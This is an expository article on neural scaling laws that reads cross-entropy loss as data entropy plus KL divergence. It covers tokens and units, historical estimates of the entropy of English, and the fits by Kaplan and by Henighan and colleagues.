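# Scaling laws for cross-entropy loss, and their reading as data entropy plus KL divergence

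## Cross-entropy, entropy and KL divergence

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a neural network's error to its number of parameters, the amount of its training data or the computation used to train it. Many of the best-known scaling laws concern autoregressive models, which predict a text, an image or a video one piece at a time. Large language models are autoregressive. The usual error measure for these models is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next. As models grow, this loss falls, and a power law plus a constant fits the curve well.

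Cross-entropy is the sum of the data's entropy, which is the lowest loss any predictor can achieve, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra loss a model incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) proposed interpreting the constant in the fitted loss curve as the entropy and the falling power law as the divergence. If they are right, a modest set of training runs is enough to estimate how much a model still has to learn and how large it must become to learn it. The decomposition is a theorem with a two-line proof, but this interpretation of the curve is an empirical claim and is harder to establish.

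### Tokens and next-token losses

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and single characters from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens beforehand. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) put typical vocabularies at tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries, and give a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English. Images can also be represented as tokens. Henighan and colleagues turned an 8×8-pixel picture into a sequence of 192 tokens, one for each of the three colour values in each of the 64 pixels.

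At each position, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which are the model's probabilities for the next token. If the token that actually follows had probability q, the loss at that position is −ln q. The loss is 0 when q is 1, 0.693 when q is 1/2, and 4.6 when q is 1/100. The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when its base is 2.

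By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−ln q(x₁, …, xₙ) = −ln q(x₁) − ln q(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A next-token predictor also assigns a probability to an entire text, and its losses on the tokens sum to the negative log of that probability. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a text of probability 0.01, and their losses of 0.693, 1.609 and 2.303 nats sum to 4.605, which is −ln 0.01. The tokens need not be independent. An average loss of 3.13 nats per token on the 192-token pictures comes to about 600 nats per picture.

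The same sum, in bits, is the length of a compressed file. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which covers, among other subjects, how the statistical structure of messages allows them to be shortened. Arithmetic coding is one way to do this. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece that belongs to the actual first token, divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and so on. After the last token, the width of the remaining interval equals the probability of the whole text, and specifying a number inside an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w binary digits. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for a complete text of any length.

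In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia data to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. The 8.9% excludes the model, which the decoder also needs. With the model included, the total was about fourteen times the size of the original data. The 8.9% is the relevant figure for scaling laws because it is the loss in other units.

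### The identity and its proof

Let p be the true distribution of the data, the source, and q the distribution of the model. The cross-entropy is the average loss when the data come from p and the predictions from q:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

The entropy H(p) is the same expression with p in both places, so it is the loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) gives

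H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

= H(p) + KL(p‖q)

To see that the second term is never negative, take the inequality ln u ≤ u − 1, which holds for every positive u and is an equality only at u = 1. With u = q(x)/p(x), and sums over the outcomes that can occur,

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0

The last step holds because p sums to one over those outcomes and q sums to at most one. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, because the entropy does not depend on q, training a model to lower its cross-entropy is equivalent to training it to lower its divergence from the true distribution.

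The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) derives the minimum differently, by changing q slightly from q = p. The first-order change in the cross-entropy cancels because any probability added to one outcome must be taken from others. The remaining change is second-order and positive, so near q = p the KL divergence behaves like the square of the error in the probabilities.

### A source with two symbols

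For example, a source that emits the symbol a with probability 0.7 and b with probability 0.3, independently each time, has entropy −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611 nats per symbol. The results for four models of this source are as follows, with the last digit rounded.

| Model's probabilities for a and b | Loss (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Divergence (nats) | Bits for 1,000 symbols |
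|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 | 881 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.632 | 0.611 | 0.022 | 912 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 1,103 |

Raising the predicted probability of a from 0.5 to 0.6 halves its error and cuts the divergence to roughly a quarter, as expected from the second-order argument. The last model always guesses the more common symbol but does worse than a coin toss, because its loss is very high whenever b occurs.

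KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The divergence of the 0.5/0.5 model from the source is 0.082 nats, but swapping the two gives 0.087. In scaling laws the true distribution always comes first, because the loss is averaged over the data.

### Only the sum is measurable

All of this relied on knowing p, which nobody knows for real text. Experimenters can still estimate H(p, q) by averaging −ln q over the tokens of text that the model has not trained on. The other two terms in the identity, the entropy and the KL divergence, both contain p, and neither can be estimated this way. Delétang and colleagues note that the source distribution is usually unknown, and *Information Capacity* (2025), another work on compression, adds that a probability model can only approximate it. Any such approximation is another q, whose divergence from p is also unknown.

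The 0.5/0.5 model has a loss of 0.693 nats on every two-symbol source. That loss is all entropy if the source is a fair coin, and all divergence if the source emits only the symbol a. The measured loss gives an upper bound on the entropy but doesn't otherwise determine how much of the loss is entropy and how much is divergence.

Counting symbols is an easy way to estimate the entropy of the toy source. This does not work for text, because almost every passage of a few hundred tokens occurs only once, with a single continuation to count. Dividing a language model's loss into entropy and KL divergence therefore requires either extrapolating the loss to models of unlimited size and training or using a separate estimate of the entropy.

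When symbols depend on earlier ones, the relevant entropy is the conditional entropy, which is the entropy of the next symbol given what came before, averaged over the possible pasts. Suppose a and b keep their overall frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3 but come in runs: an a follows an a with probability 0.85, and a b follows a b with probability 0.65. The conditional entropy is then 0.490 nats. A model that ignores the past and always assigns 0.7 and 0.3 was perfect on the earlier source. Its loss here is still 0.611 nats, but 0.121 of that is now divergence.

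A longer context can lower the conditional entropy and, on average, never raises it. If the source's statistics do not change over time, the conditional entropy approaches a limit, called the entropy rate, as the context grows. In the example, one symbol of context is enough to reach this limit. Natural language has much longer dependencies, so the lowest loss a model with a limited context can achieve may be above the entropy rate.

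### Nats per token and bits per byte

One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443 bits. That conversion is harmless. The "per token" is more awkward, because tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of pieces. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) states the principle behind the usual remedy: the information in a test text, as a given model scores it, is the same total whether one divides it by words or by bytes. A byte is the eight-bit unit in which computers store text, one per character for most English. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large public collection of training text, gives the formula

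bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss in nats per token) / ln 2

and *Byte Language Models* (2026) still uses it. On the Pile, the tokenizer of the model GPT-2 produces 0.29335 tokens per byte, so a loss of 2 nats per token is 0.85 bits per byte. Llama 2's compression to 8.9% works out at 0.71 bits per byte, since each original byte had eight bits.

The number of bytes per token depends on the kind of text. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) compared the tokenizers of 80 models and found a median of 4.6 bytes per token for news, 4.2 for English encyclopedia articles and 3.7 for Python code. At these medians, a loss of two nats per token equals 0.63 bits per byte on news and 0.78 on code. For encyclopedia articles in other languages, the figure ranged from 1.9 to 4.2 bytes per token depending on the model, so two models with the same loss per token can differ by more than a factor of two in loss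 per byte.

Even bits per byte is not a neutral way to compare models. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, considered untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token but encodes the text in fewer tokens. The two effects do not cancel, and on English web text bits per byte is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Cross-entropy is entropy plus KL divergence, and the entropy of the text per byte is the same for every reversible tokenizer. The whole difference between these models therefore lies in the divergence, which varies because equal probabilities over different vocabularies imply different distributions over text.

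### Model size, data and compute

Scaling laws express the loss as a function of three quantities. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens in training. C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. The three are tied together by

C ≈ 6ND

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues explain the factor of 6. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each parameter, takes about twice as many. The estimate leaves out attention operations that grow in number with the length of the context, which were a small part of the total for the models they studied. The formula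 can be checked against Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, reports 5.76 × 10²³.

D in this formula counts every token processed in training, including repeats, so it exceeds the size of the dataset if training goes over the same data more than once. The definition of N varies between papers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that assigns a list of numbers to each vocabulary entry, while the Chinchilla paper counted all parameters. The difference hardly matters for a large model, but embeddings can make up most of a small model's parameters. For example, a model with two layers and width 128, the smallest shape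 in one of Kaplan and colleagues' main comparisons, has about 6.4 million parameters in its token embeddings and 0.4 million elsewhere.

### Power laws on logarithmic axes

A pure power law has the form L(x) = (x₀/x)^α, where x stands for N, D or C. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = α ln x₀ − α ln x

which is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in x multiplies L by the same factor, 10^−α.

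Adding a constant to the power law, L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α, bends its straight line on a log-log plot. The slope at any point is −α times the power-law term's share of the loss, so the curve is steepest at small x and flattens towards L∞ as that share shrinks. Researchers call the fitted constant L∞ (or E) the irreducible loss and the remainder, L − L∞, the reducible loss. The reducible loss is a pure power law, so its plot is straight. In Henighan and colleagues' plots of image, video and mathematics results, the full loss curves level off, while the reducible losses fall along nearly straight lines.

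A hypothetical example shows how much it matters to subtract the right constant. In this example, the true constant is 2 nats and the remainder halves with every tenfold increase in x.

| x | Loss | Loss − 2 | Loss − 1.9 | Loss − 2.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

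With the constant at 2, each step multiplies the remainder by exactly 0.5. If the constant is too low, at 1.9, the factors rise from 0.53 to 0.67 and the line flattens. If it is too high, at 2.05, they fall from 0.48 to 0.33 and the line steepens, since the remainder would reach zero at a finite size. All three lines are close to straight over the first three rows, and a little noise in the measurements would hide the difference. By the last row, the estimated reducible loss is 0.1 nats with the constant at 2, 0.2 at 1.9 and 0.05 at 2.05, so an error of 5% or less in the constant doubles or halves the estimated divergence.

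## Early estimates of the entropy of text and the first neural scaling laws, 1951 to early 2020

An independent estimate of the entropy of text would show which constant to subtract from a loss curve. Researchers have tried to estimate it since 1951, using people, word counts, compression programs and neural networks as predictors. In the 2010s, others began to measure how the error of neural networks falls as data and models grow. Kaplan and colleagues connected the two subjects in January 2020, when they noticed that two of their fitted curves would eventually contradict each other. They suggested that the point where the curves cross might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

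### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon began by estimating the entropy of English from published tables of letter frequencies. For a 26-letter alphabet, the entropy is 4.70 bits per letter if all letters are equally likely and 4.14 with their real frequencies. It falls to 3.56 for a reader who knows the preceding letter and to about 3.3 for one who knows the preceding two. For longer contexts, which the tables did not cover, Shannon turned to people, because anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics.

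In the experiment, a subject guesses the next character of an unfamiliar passage, either one of the 26 letters or a space, until the guess is correct. The experimenter records the number of guesses, and the subject moves on to the next character. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject guessed 79 correctly on the first attempt and needed more than five attempts for eight.

The list of numbers contains the same information as the passage. Suppose the subject had an identical twin who always guesses in the same order. Given the number 3, the twin discards two guesses and writes down the third, and in this way recovers the whole text. The sequence of numbers therefore has the same entropy as the text, and it is easier to analyse because most of the numbers are 1. If qᵢ is the fraction of characters that took i guesses, the entropy F per character satisfies

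Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

For example, suppose a subject is right on the first guess 75% of the time and on the second guess 25% of the time. Every character might be a choice between two letters with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The same record of guesses could also arise if half of the characters were certain and the other half were fair coin tosses between two letters, which averages 0.5 bits per character. These two values are the upper and lower bounds. They differ because the guesses show how the subject ranks the letters, but not how much more likely one letter is than the next.

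Shannon took his samples from a biography, *Jefferson the Virginian*, and calculated the bounds for different amounts of preceding text.

| Letters known | Lower bound (bits per letter) | Upper bound (bits per letter) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The first two rows come from frequency tables. Each of the others rests on only a hundred samples, which is why the lower bound rises between 9 and 14 letters. Matt Mahoney, a data-compression researcher, recalculated the last row and got 0.65 and 1.24 from the raw counts, but 0.68 and 1.43 after smoothing them with his own method. The proof of the lower bound assumes a perfect predictor. Shannon thought, from rough calculations, that the gap between the true entropy and the bound more than made up for human mistakes. He also noted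 that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry are generally harder to guess than ordinary literary prose, so the entropy of English depends on the kind of text.

### Bets and word counts

In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King removed the gap between the bounds by asking people to bet. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, a set of university lectures, explains the method. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and divides it among the 27 possible next characters. The stake on the correct character pays 27 for 1, the other stakes are lost, and the gambler divides the new total again. After n characters the wealth is

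Sₙ = 27ⁿ × b

where b is the product of the fractions that the gambler placed on the characters that occurred. The estimate of the entropy is log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ, which simplifies to −(1/n) log₂ b. This is the cross-entropy loss, with the gambler as the model, so on a long enough text it is an upper bound on the entropy. Someone whose wealth grew tenfold with each character would score 4.75 − 3.32 = 1.43 bits.

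Tune gives Cover and King's result for *Jefferson the Virginian* as 1.34 bits per letter, Teahan and Cleary's *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (1996) gives their bound as 1.25, and Kontoyiannis gives a range of 1.25 to 1.35. Cover and King had twelve subjects. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii later used Shannon's guessing game with 683 subjects and more than 100,000 guesses. According to the editorial *Information Theory and Language*, they estimated about 1.4 bits per character from all trials and 1.22 from the trials in which people guessed well. The second figure is probably closer to the entropy, because poor guessing inflates the estimate.

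Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, built a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. They estimated its probabilities from 583 million words of news, legal proceedings, office correspondence, novels and encyclopedias. For three-word sequences that were rare in that text, the model relied more on the frequencies of pairs and single words. They measured its cross-entropy on the Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose with 5.96 million characters, and got 1.75 bits per character. The choice of words accounted for 1.61 bits, and the spelling of unknown words, capitalization and spacing accounted for the rest.

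The figure is a valid upper bound only if the model's builders make no use of the test text. Otherwise they could build a model that assigns probability 1 to the Brown Corpus and scores zero bits. Brown and colleagues' bound is looser than those from human subjects, but it is based on millions of characters, while earlier researchers had used a few hundred at most. They called the model's basic idea "almost moronic" as linguistics and expected others to beat the model.

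### Hilberg's hypothesis

All of these figures come from limited contexts. In 1990, the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reread Shannon's data and concluded that with unlimited context the entropy rate might be zero. He proposed that the entropy per letter in a text of n letters is

A n^(β−1), with β about 0.5

Under Hilberg's conjecture, the entropy per letter falls as one over the square root of the text's length, so four times as much text halves it. The total information in a text would still grow with its length, but less than proportionally. If Hilberg is right, a predictor with unlimited context has no irreducible loss, and all of its remaining loss is KL divergence.

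Shannon's bounds are too far apart to test a square-root law well. The law predicts that entropy falls by a factor of about 3.2 between 9 and 100 known letters. Each bound falls by a factor of only 1.6 or 1.7, but the entropy itself could have fallen by a factor of 3.5 if it was near the upper bound at 9 letters and near the lower bound at 100.

Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*, tested the hypothesis by compressing 20 collections of text in six languages, the largest of 7.8 gigabytes. Their program used prediction by partial matching (PPM), which estimates the probability of each character by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the last few characters, and passes these probabilities to an arithmetic coder. They compressed the first 64 characters of each collection, then the first 128, and so on, and fitted two curves to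 the compressed size per character. The first was Hilberg's formula plus a constant, A n^(β−1) + h, which has the same form as later scaling laws. The second was the exponential of such a formula, which approaches its limit more slowly.

For English, the power law plus constant gave a limit of 1.304 bits per character, while the exponential form gave 1.134. Takahira and colleagues preferred the lower figure because the exponential form fitted better on average, with an error of 0.0084 against 0.0113. For the *Wall Street Journal* collection, the two limits were 1.32 and 1.06, though the curves are hard to tell apart by eye. Even with gigabytes of data, the choice of formula changed the estimated limit by more than 10%.

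Takahira and colleagues took their results as evidence against Hilberg's claim. If the entropy rate were zero, the logarithm of the compressed size per character should fall without limit, but their plots bent slightly upwards at the largest sizes. The bend is suggestive, but the program could match at most 32 characters of context, while Hilberg's claim concerns contexts of any length. A compressor's limit is also only an upper bound on the entropy rate, so a positive limit does not rule out a rate of zero, and they accepted that they could not exclude it completely. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, still calls the question open. She measured a related family of entropies in novels and found that a power of the logarithm of the length often describes their growth as well as a power law does, or better.

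### Learning curves for neural networks

A learning curve here shows how the error of a type of model falls as its training set grows. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured these curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). For each task, they trained models on subsets of the data, each about twice as large as the last. They searched for the best model size for each subset and tested all the models for a task on the same held-out data. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

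The errors fell as power laws of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Earlier theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. Better architectures lowered the curves without making them steeper. Hestness and colleagues described a full learning curve as having three regions:

- With very little data, a model can do no better than guess from the overall frequencies of the answers.
- With more data, the error falls as a power law.
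- With enough data, the curve levels off at an irreducible error, which is due to randomness in the data themselves.

They also found a plateau with a different cause. When they kept a translation model at 17 or 48 million parameters and added data, a power law plus a constant fitted the errors well. The constant was the error that remained when a model of that size had reached its capacity, and a larger model could reduce it. A curve that levels off therefore does not by itself show that a model has reached the entropy of its data.

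Two years later, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, used the power laws to forecast what better models would need. For language, they set targets near estimated lower bounds on the entropy of English. They calculated that models that predict single characters would need 971 times as much data as the best models of the time to reach the target. For word-level models, they estimated that a hundredfold increase in data would require about 23 billion parameters, up from about one billion. Their formula had no constant term, which is risky for a target so close to the entropy, because a pure power law reaches any positive loss with a finite amount of data. If the loss actually levels off just below the target, reaching it takes far more data than the formula predicts, and if the loss levels off above the target, no amount of data is enough.

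In *Cross Entropy of Neural Language Models at Infinity*, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018) had already used learning curves to estimate the entropy rate. They wrote the cross-entropy as entropy plus KL divergence, trained neural networks on growing amounts of news text and fitted a power law plus a constant. Their best English model reached 1.21 bits per character. Extrapolating to unlimited data gave 1.14, and a joint formula with one power law for data, one for context length and a shared constant gave 1.12. They warned that the joint fit was sensitive to which measurements they included.

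Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii also fitted the data curve for two simpler predictors on the same English text. The constant was 1.14 bits for the neural network, 1.21 for a model based on counts of character sequences, and 1.30 for PPM compression. The text has only one entropy rate, so at least two of these constants are too high, presumably because the simpler predictors would miss some regularities even with unlimited data. They therefore presented their results as upper bounds.

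### Kaplan and colleagues' power laws

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published fits over a much wider range. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The models had 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and the datasets 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The trend of loss with compute covered eight orders of magnitude.

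| What limits the loss | Fitted loss (nats per token) | Increase needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, with ample data and training | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | about 9,000 times |
| Data, with a large model and early stopping | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, with the best model size for each budget | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | about 1,000,000 times |

Early stopping means ending training when the loss on the test data stops improving. C in the last formula is the minimum compute, which assumes training in small batches. It is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and vocabulary and have no deeper meaning.

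None of the three formulas includes a term for irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curves must level off, because the entropy of language is not zero, but they saw no sign of leveling in their measurements. They inferred that the minimum must be well below the losses they had reached. For their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the first formula gives a loss of about 2.3 nats per token.

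### Where the curves cross

The omission leads to a contradiction at larger scales. Kaplan and colleagues found that most of any increase in the compute budget C should go to a larger model, since large models learn more from each token. The compute-optimal number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. But the data formula gives the lowest loss that even a very large model can reach with D tokens. If D grows as C^0.27, this minimum falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.095), or about C^−0.026. The loss in the compute formula falls almost twice as fast, as C^−0.050, so at large enough C the formula predicts a loss below the minimum.

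The following values come from the constants in Kaplan and colleagues' summary tables.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Optimal parameters | Optimal tokens | Loss from the compute formula | Lowest loss with that much data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 trillion | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

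The curves meet just above 10,000 petaflop/s-days. In the last row, the compute formula predicts a loss of 1.33 nats, although the loss should be at least 1.49 with a dataset of that size. The problem also appears as overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data that do not carry over to new text. According to Kaplan and colleagues' fits, D must grow as C^0.54 to control overfitting, an exponent twice that of the compute-optimal recipe. Very large models trained by the recipe would apparently overfit even if they saw every token only once.

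Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these values could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction. The two curves meet at a very shallow angle, so a small change in either moves the crossing a long way. Another formula in the same paper gives the optimal data as 4 × 10¹⁰ tokens times C^0.26, which moves the crossing to about 10⁵ petaflop/s-days and 1.49 nats.

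As Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged, the most obvious interpretation is that at least one of the formulas stops working at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that if models cannot grow past this point without qualitatively different data requirements, they may have already extracted all the reliable information in the text. The loss at the crossing, 1.7 nats per token, would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of language per token, and the real curve would level off there or earlier. WebText2 has 4.3 characters per token, so this loss is about 0.57 bits per character, slightly below Shannon's lower bound.

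The crossing is weak evidence for any particular value of the entropy. Neither formula has a term for the entropy, and two slightly inaccurate power laws would also cross. The crossing is also well outside the measured range, at several hundred times the size of the largest model in the study. It does show that the compute and data trends cannot both continue indefinitely under the compute-optimal recipe.

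Kaplan and colleagues also considered the effect of appending a random string of tokens to every passage. No model could predict the string, so every loss would rise by the same amount. The crossing would occur at the same compute and model size, but at a higher loss. They argued that the distance from this noise floor would be a more meaningful measure of performance than the total loss, and that even a small decrease in it might correspond to a large improvement in quality. This distance is the reducible loss. But if ordinary text also has a floor, formulas without a constant term have the wrong form. Nine months later, Henighan and colleagues, who had found the same contradiction in image models, added the constant to the formula.

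## The loss read as entropy plus divergence, October 2020

Henighan and colleagues tested whether the power laws for text also hold for other data by training transformers on images, videos, captioned images and mathematical problems. Most of the loss curves visibly bent towards a limit within the range of the experiments, which the curves for language had not done. This allowed the researchers to fit a constant to each curve.

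### Five kinds of data

The models for images, videos and mathematics were nearly the same except for the length of their token sequences. They ranged from about 12,000 to 3 billion parameters, not counting embeddings.

- Images came from YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million web images, which the researchers shrank to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels. With one token per colour value, a picture has 192, 768 or 3,072 tokens. They also used 64×64 pictures that a separate neural network had compressed into 256 or 1,024 codes.
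- Videos came from about 100 hours of web clips. Each training sequence held 16 frames of 256 codes each, or 4,096 tokens.
- Captioned images combined a 32×32 picture with up to 128 text tokens. Some models saw the caption first and others the picture first.
- Mathematical problems came from a program that writes questions and answers in algebra, arithmetic, calculus, probability and other subjects. Only the characters of the answers counted towards the loss.
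- For language, they reused the losses of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had built earlier in 2020, and of its smaller relatives.

### Two curves for each kind of data

For the model-size curve, L(N), Henighan and colleagues trained each model as close as they could to convergence, the point where more training no longer lowers the loss, with enough data to avoid overfitting. The compute curve, L(C), does not need converged models. Each training run traces a path of loss against the compute used so far, and the lower edge of all these paths, the frontier, shows the lowest loss that any model reached with each amount of compute. Henighan and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to this frontier and forced the fitted curve to lie below it. A curve above the frontier would predict a higher loss than one of the runs had already reached with the same compute.

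The following are some of their fits, in nats per token, with C in petaflop/s-days.

| Data | Loss by model size | Loss by compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 | 3.12 + (N / 80)^−0.24 | 3.13 + (C / 1.8 × 10⁻⁸)^−0.19 |
| Images, 16×16 | 2.64 + (N / 280)^−0.22 | 2.64 + (C / 1.6 × 10⁻⁸)^−0.16 |
| Images, 32×32 | 2.20 + (N / 63)^−0.13 | 2.21 + (C / 3.6 × 10⁻⁹)^−0.10 |
| Video | 1.01 + (N / 3.7 × 10⁴)^−0.24 | 0.95 + (C / 2.2 × 10⁻⁵)^−0.14 |
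| Mathematics, harder test | 0.28 + (N / 1.1 × 10⁴)^−0.16 | 0.14 + (C / 1.4 × 10⁻⁵)^−0.17 |
| Language | (N / 1.47 × 10¹⁴)^−0.070 | (C / 3.47 × 10⁸)^−0.048 |

A tenfold increase in parameters removes 42% of the reducible loss for 8×8 images but 26% for 32×32 images. The constant per token falls as resolution rises, presumably because neighbouring pixels become more alike. But the number of tokens quadruples each time the width and height double, so the constant per image still grows.

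The same frontier gives the best model size for each compute budget. The best size grew roughly as C^0.7 for every kind of data, though later work on language corrected this exponent downwards. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement for 32×32 images and got an exponent of 0.55, compared with Henighan and colleagues' 0.65. They attribute the overestimate to the use of losses from partway through long training runs in place of the final losses of shorter runs. Partway losses are usually too high because the smallest adjustments come at the end of the training schedule. The frontier is built from such losses, so the same error affects the compute curves and perhaps their constants.

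### The interpretation and its assumptions

Henighan and colleagues proposed that

L∞ ≈ H(p)

(x₀/x)^α ≈ KL(p‖q)

The loss is always entropy plus divergence, so if the constant equals the entropy, the rest is the divergence. For the constant to equal the entropy, the loss must fall to the entropy as the amount of data goes to infinity, followed by model size and compute. This requires an infinitely large transformer to be able to match the source exactly. The order matters because a huge model can memorize limited data, and would need regularization, a restraint on training that discourages memorization. The extrapolation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest experiment.

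The main evidence for the interpretation is that the reducible losses follow nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes, even where they are much smaller than the constant. For 8×8 images, the line continues down to a reducible loss of a few nats out of about 600. Henighan and colleagues also tracked the loss on individual 32×32 test images, chosen at random, and in essentially every case it fell with model size as a power law plus a constant. Under their interpretation, the constant for a single image x is −ln p(x), the loss of a predictor that assigns the true probabilities.

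Straight lines show that the formula fits without establishing that the constant is the entropy. If transformers of every size missed some regularity worth 50 nats per image, the fitted constant would be 50 nats above the entropy and the lines would be just as straight. Hestness and colleagues had already seen translation models level off because of their limited capacity.

A month later, Cho (2020) suggested in *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli* that the shape of the curves may come from the logarithmic loss, regardless of the model or data. His example is a learner who estimates how often a coin lands heads. After n tosses, a few more tosses change the loss in proportion to their number divided by n, so returns diminish as they do for neural networks. Cho said the derivation contains several leaps of faith. Diminishing returns alone also do not explain why the exponent is 0.13 for one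 kind of image and 0.24 for another.

### Compute curves and model-size curves

Henighan and colleagues trusted the compute curves more than the model-size curves when they estimated entropy. L(N) describes converged models, but their largest models had not fully converged, so the losses of those models are somewhat too high. These losses also have the most influence on where the curve levels off. The compute curve does not assume convergence, and researchers could in principle extend it indefinitely with more data, larger models and more training steps.

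For video, the model-size fit gives a constant of 1.01 nats per token and the compute fit gives 0.95, a difference of about 250 nats over the 4,096 tokens of a clip. If the largest models were undertrained, one would expect the model-size fit to give the higher constant, as it does here. For the 64×64 images compressed into codes, the difference is larger and has the opposite sign. With the shorter code, the model-size fit gives 3.99 and the compute fit gives 4.09. Some of the training runs on these compressed images became unstable, which visibly disturbed the trends in the worst case.

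### Mathematics, where the entropy is known

The entropy of most data sources is unknown, but if a mathematical question has a fixed answer, the conditional entropy of that answer is zero, because someone who can solve the question can predict every character with certainty. Henighan and colleagues point this out, yet their fitted loss curves for mathematics level off at 0.28 nats per token as model size grows and at 0.14 as compute grows.

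These fits use a test with harder problems than the training data. The generator's difficulty setting ran from 3 to 10 in training and was 12 in this test, which also had some other changes that made the problems more complex. Models of different sizes with the same training loss performed about equally at each level of difficulty, so a larger model did better on hard problems only because it also did better on the training distribution. Henighan and colleagues expected some loss to remain on problems beyond the training range even if the training loss went to zero.

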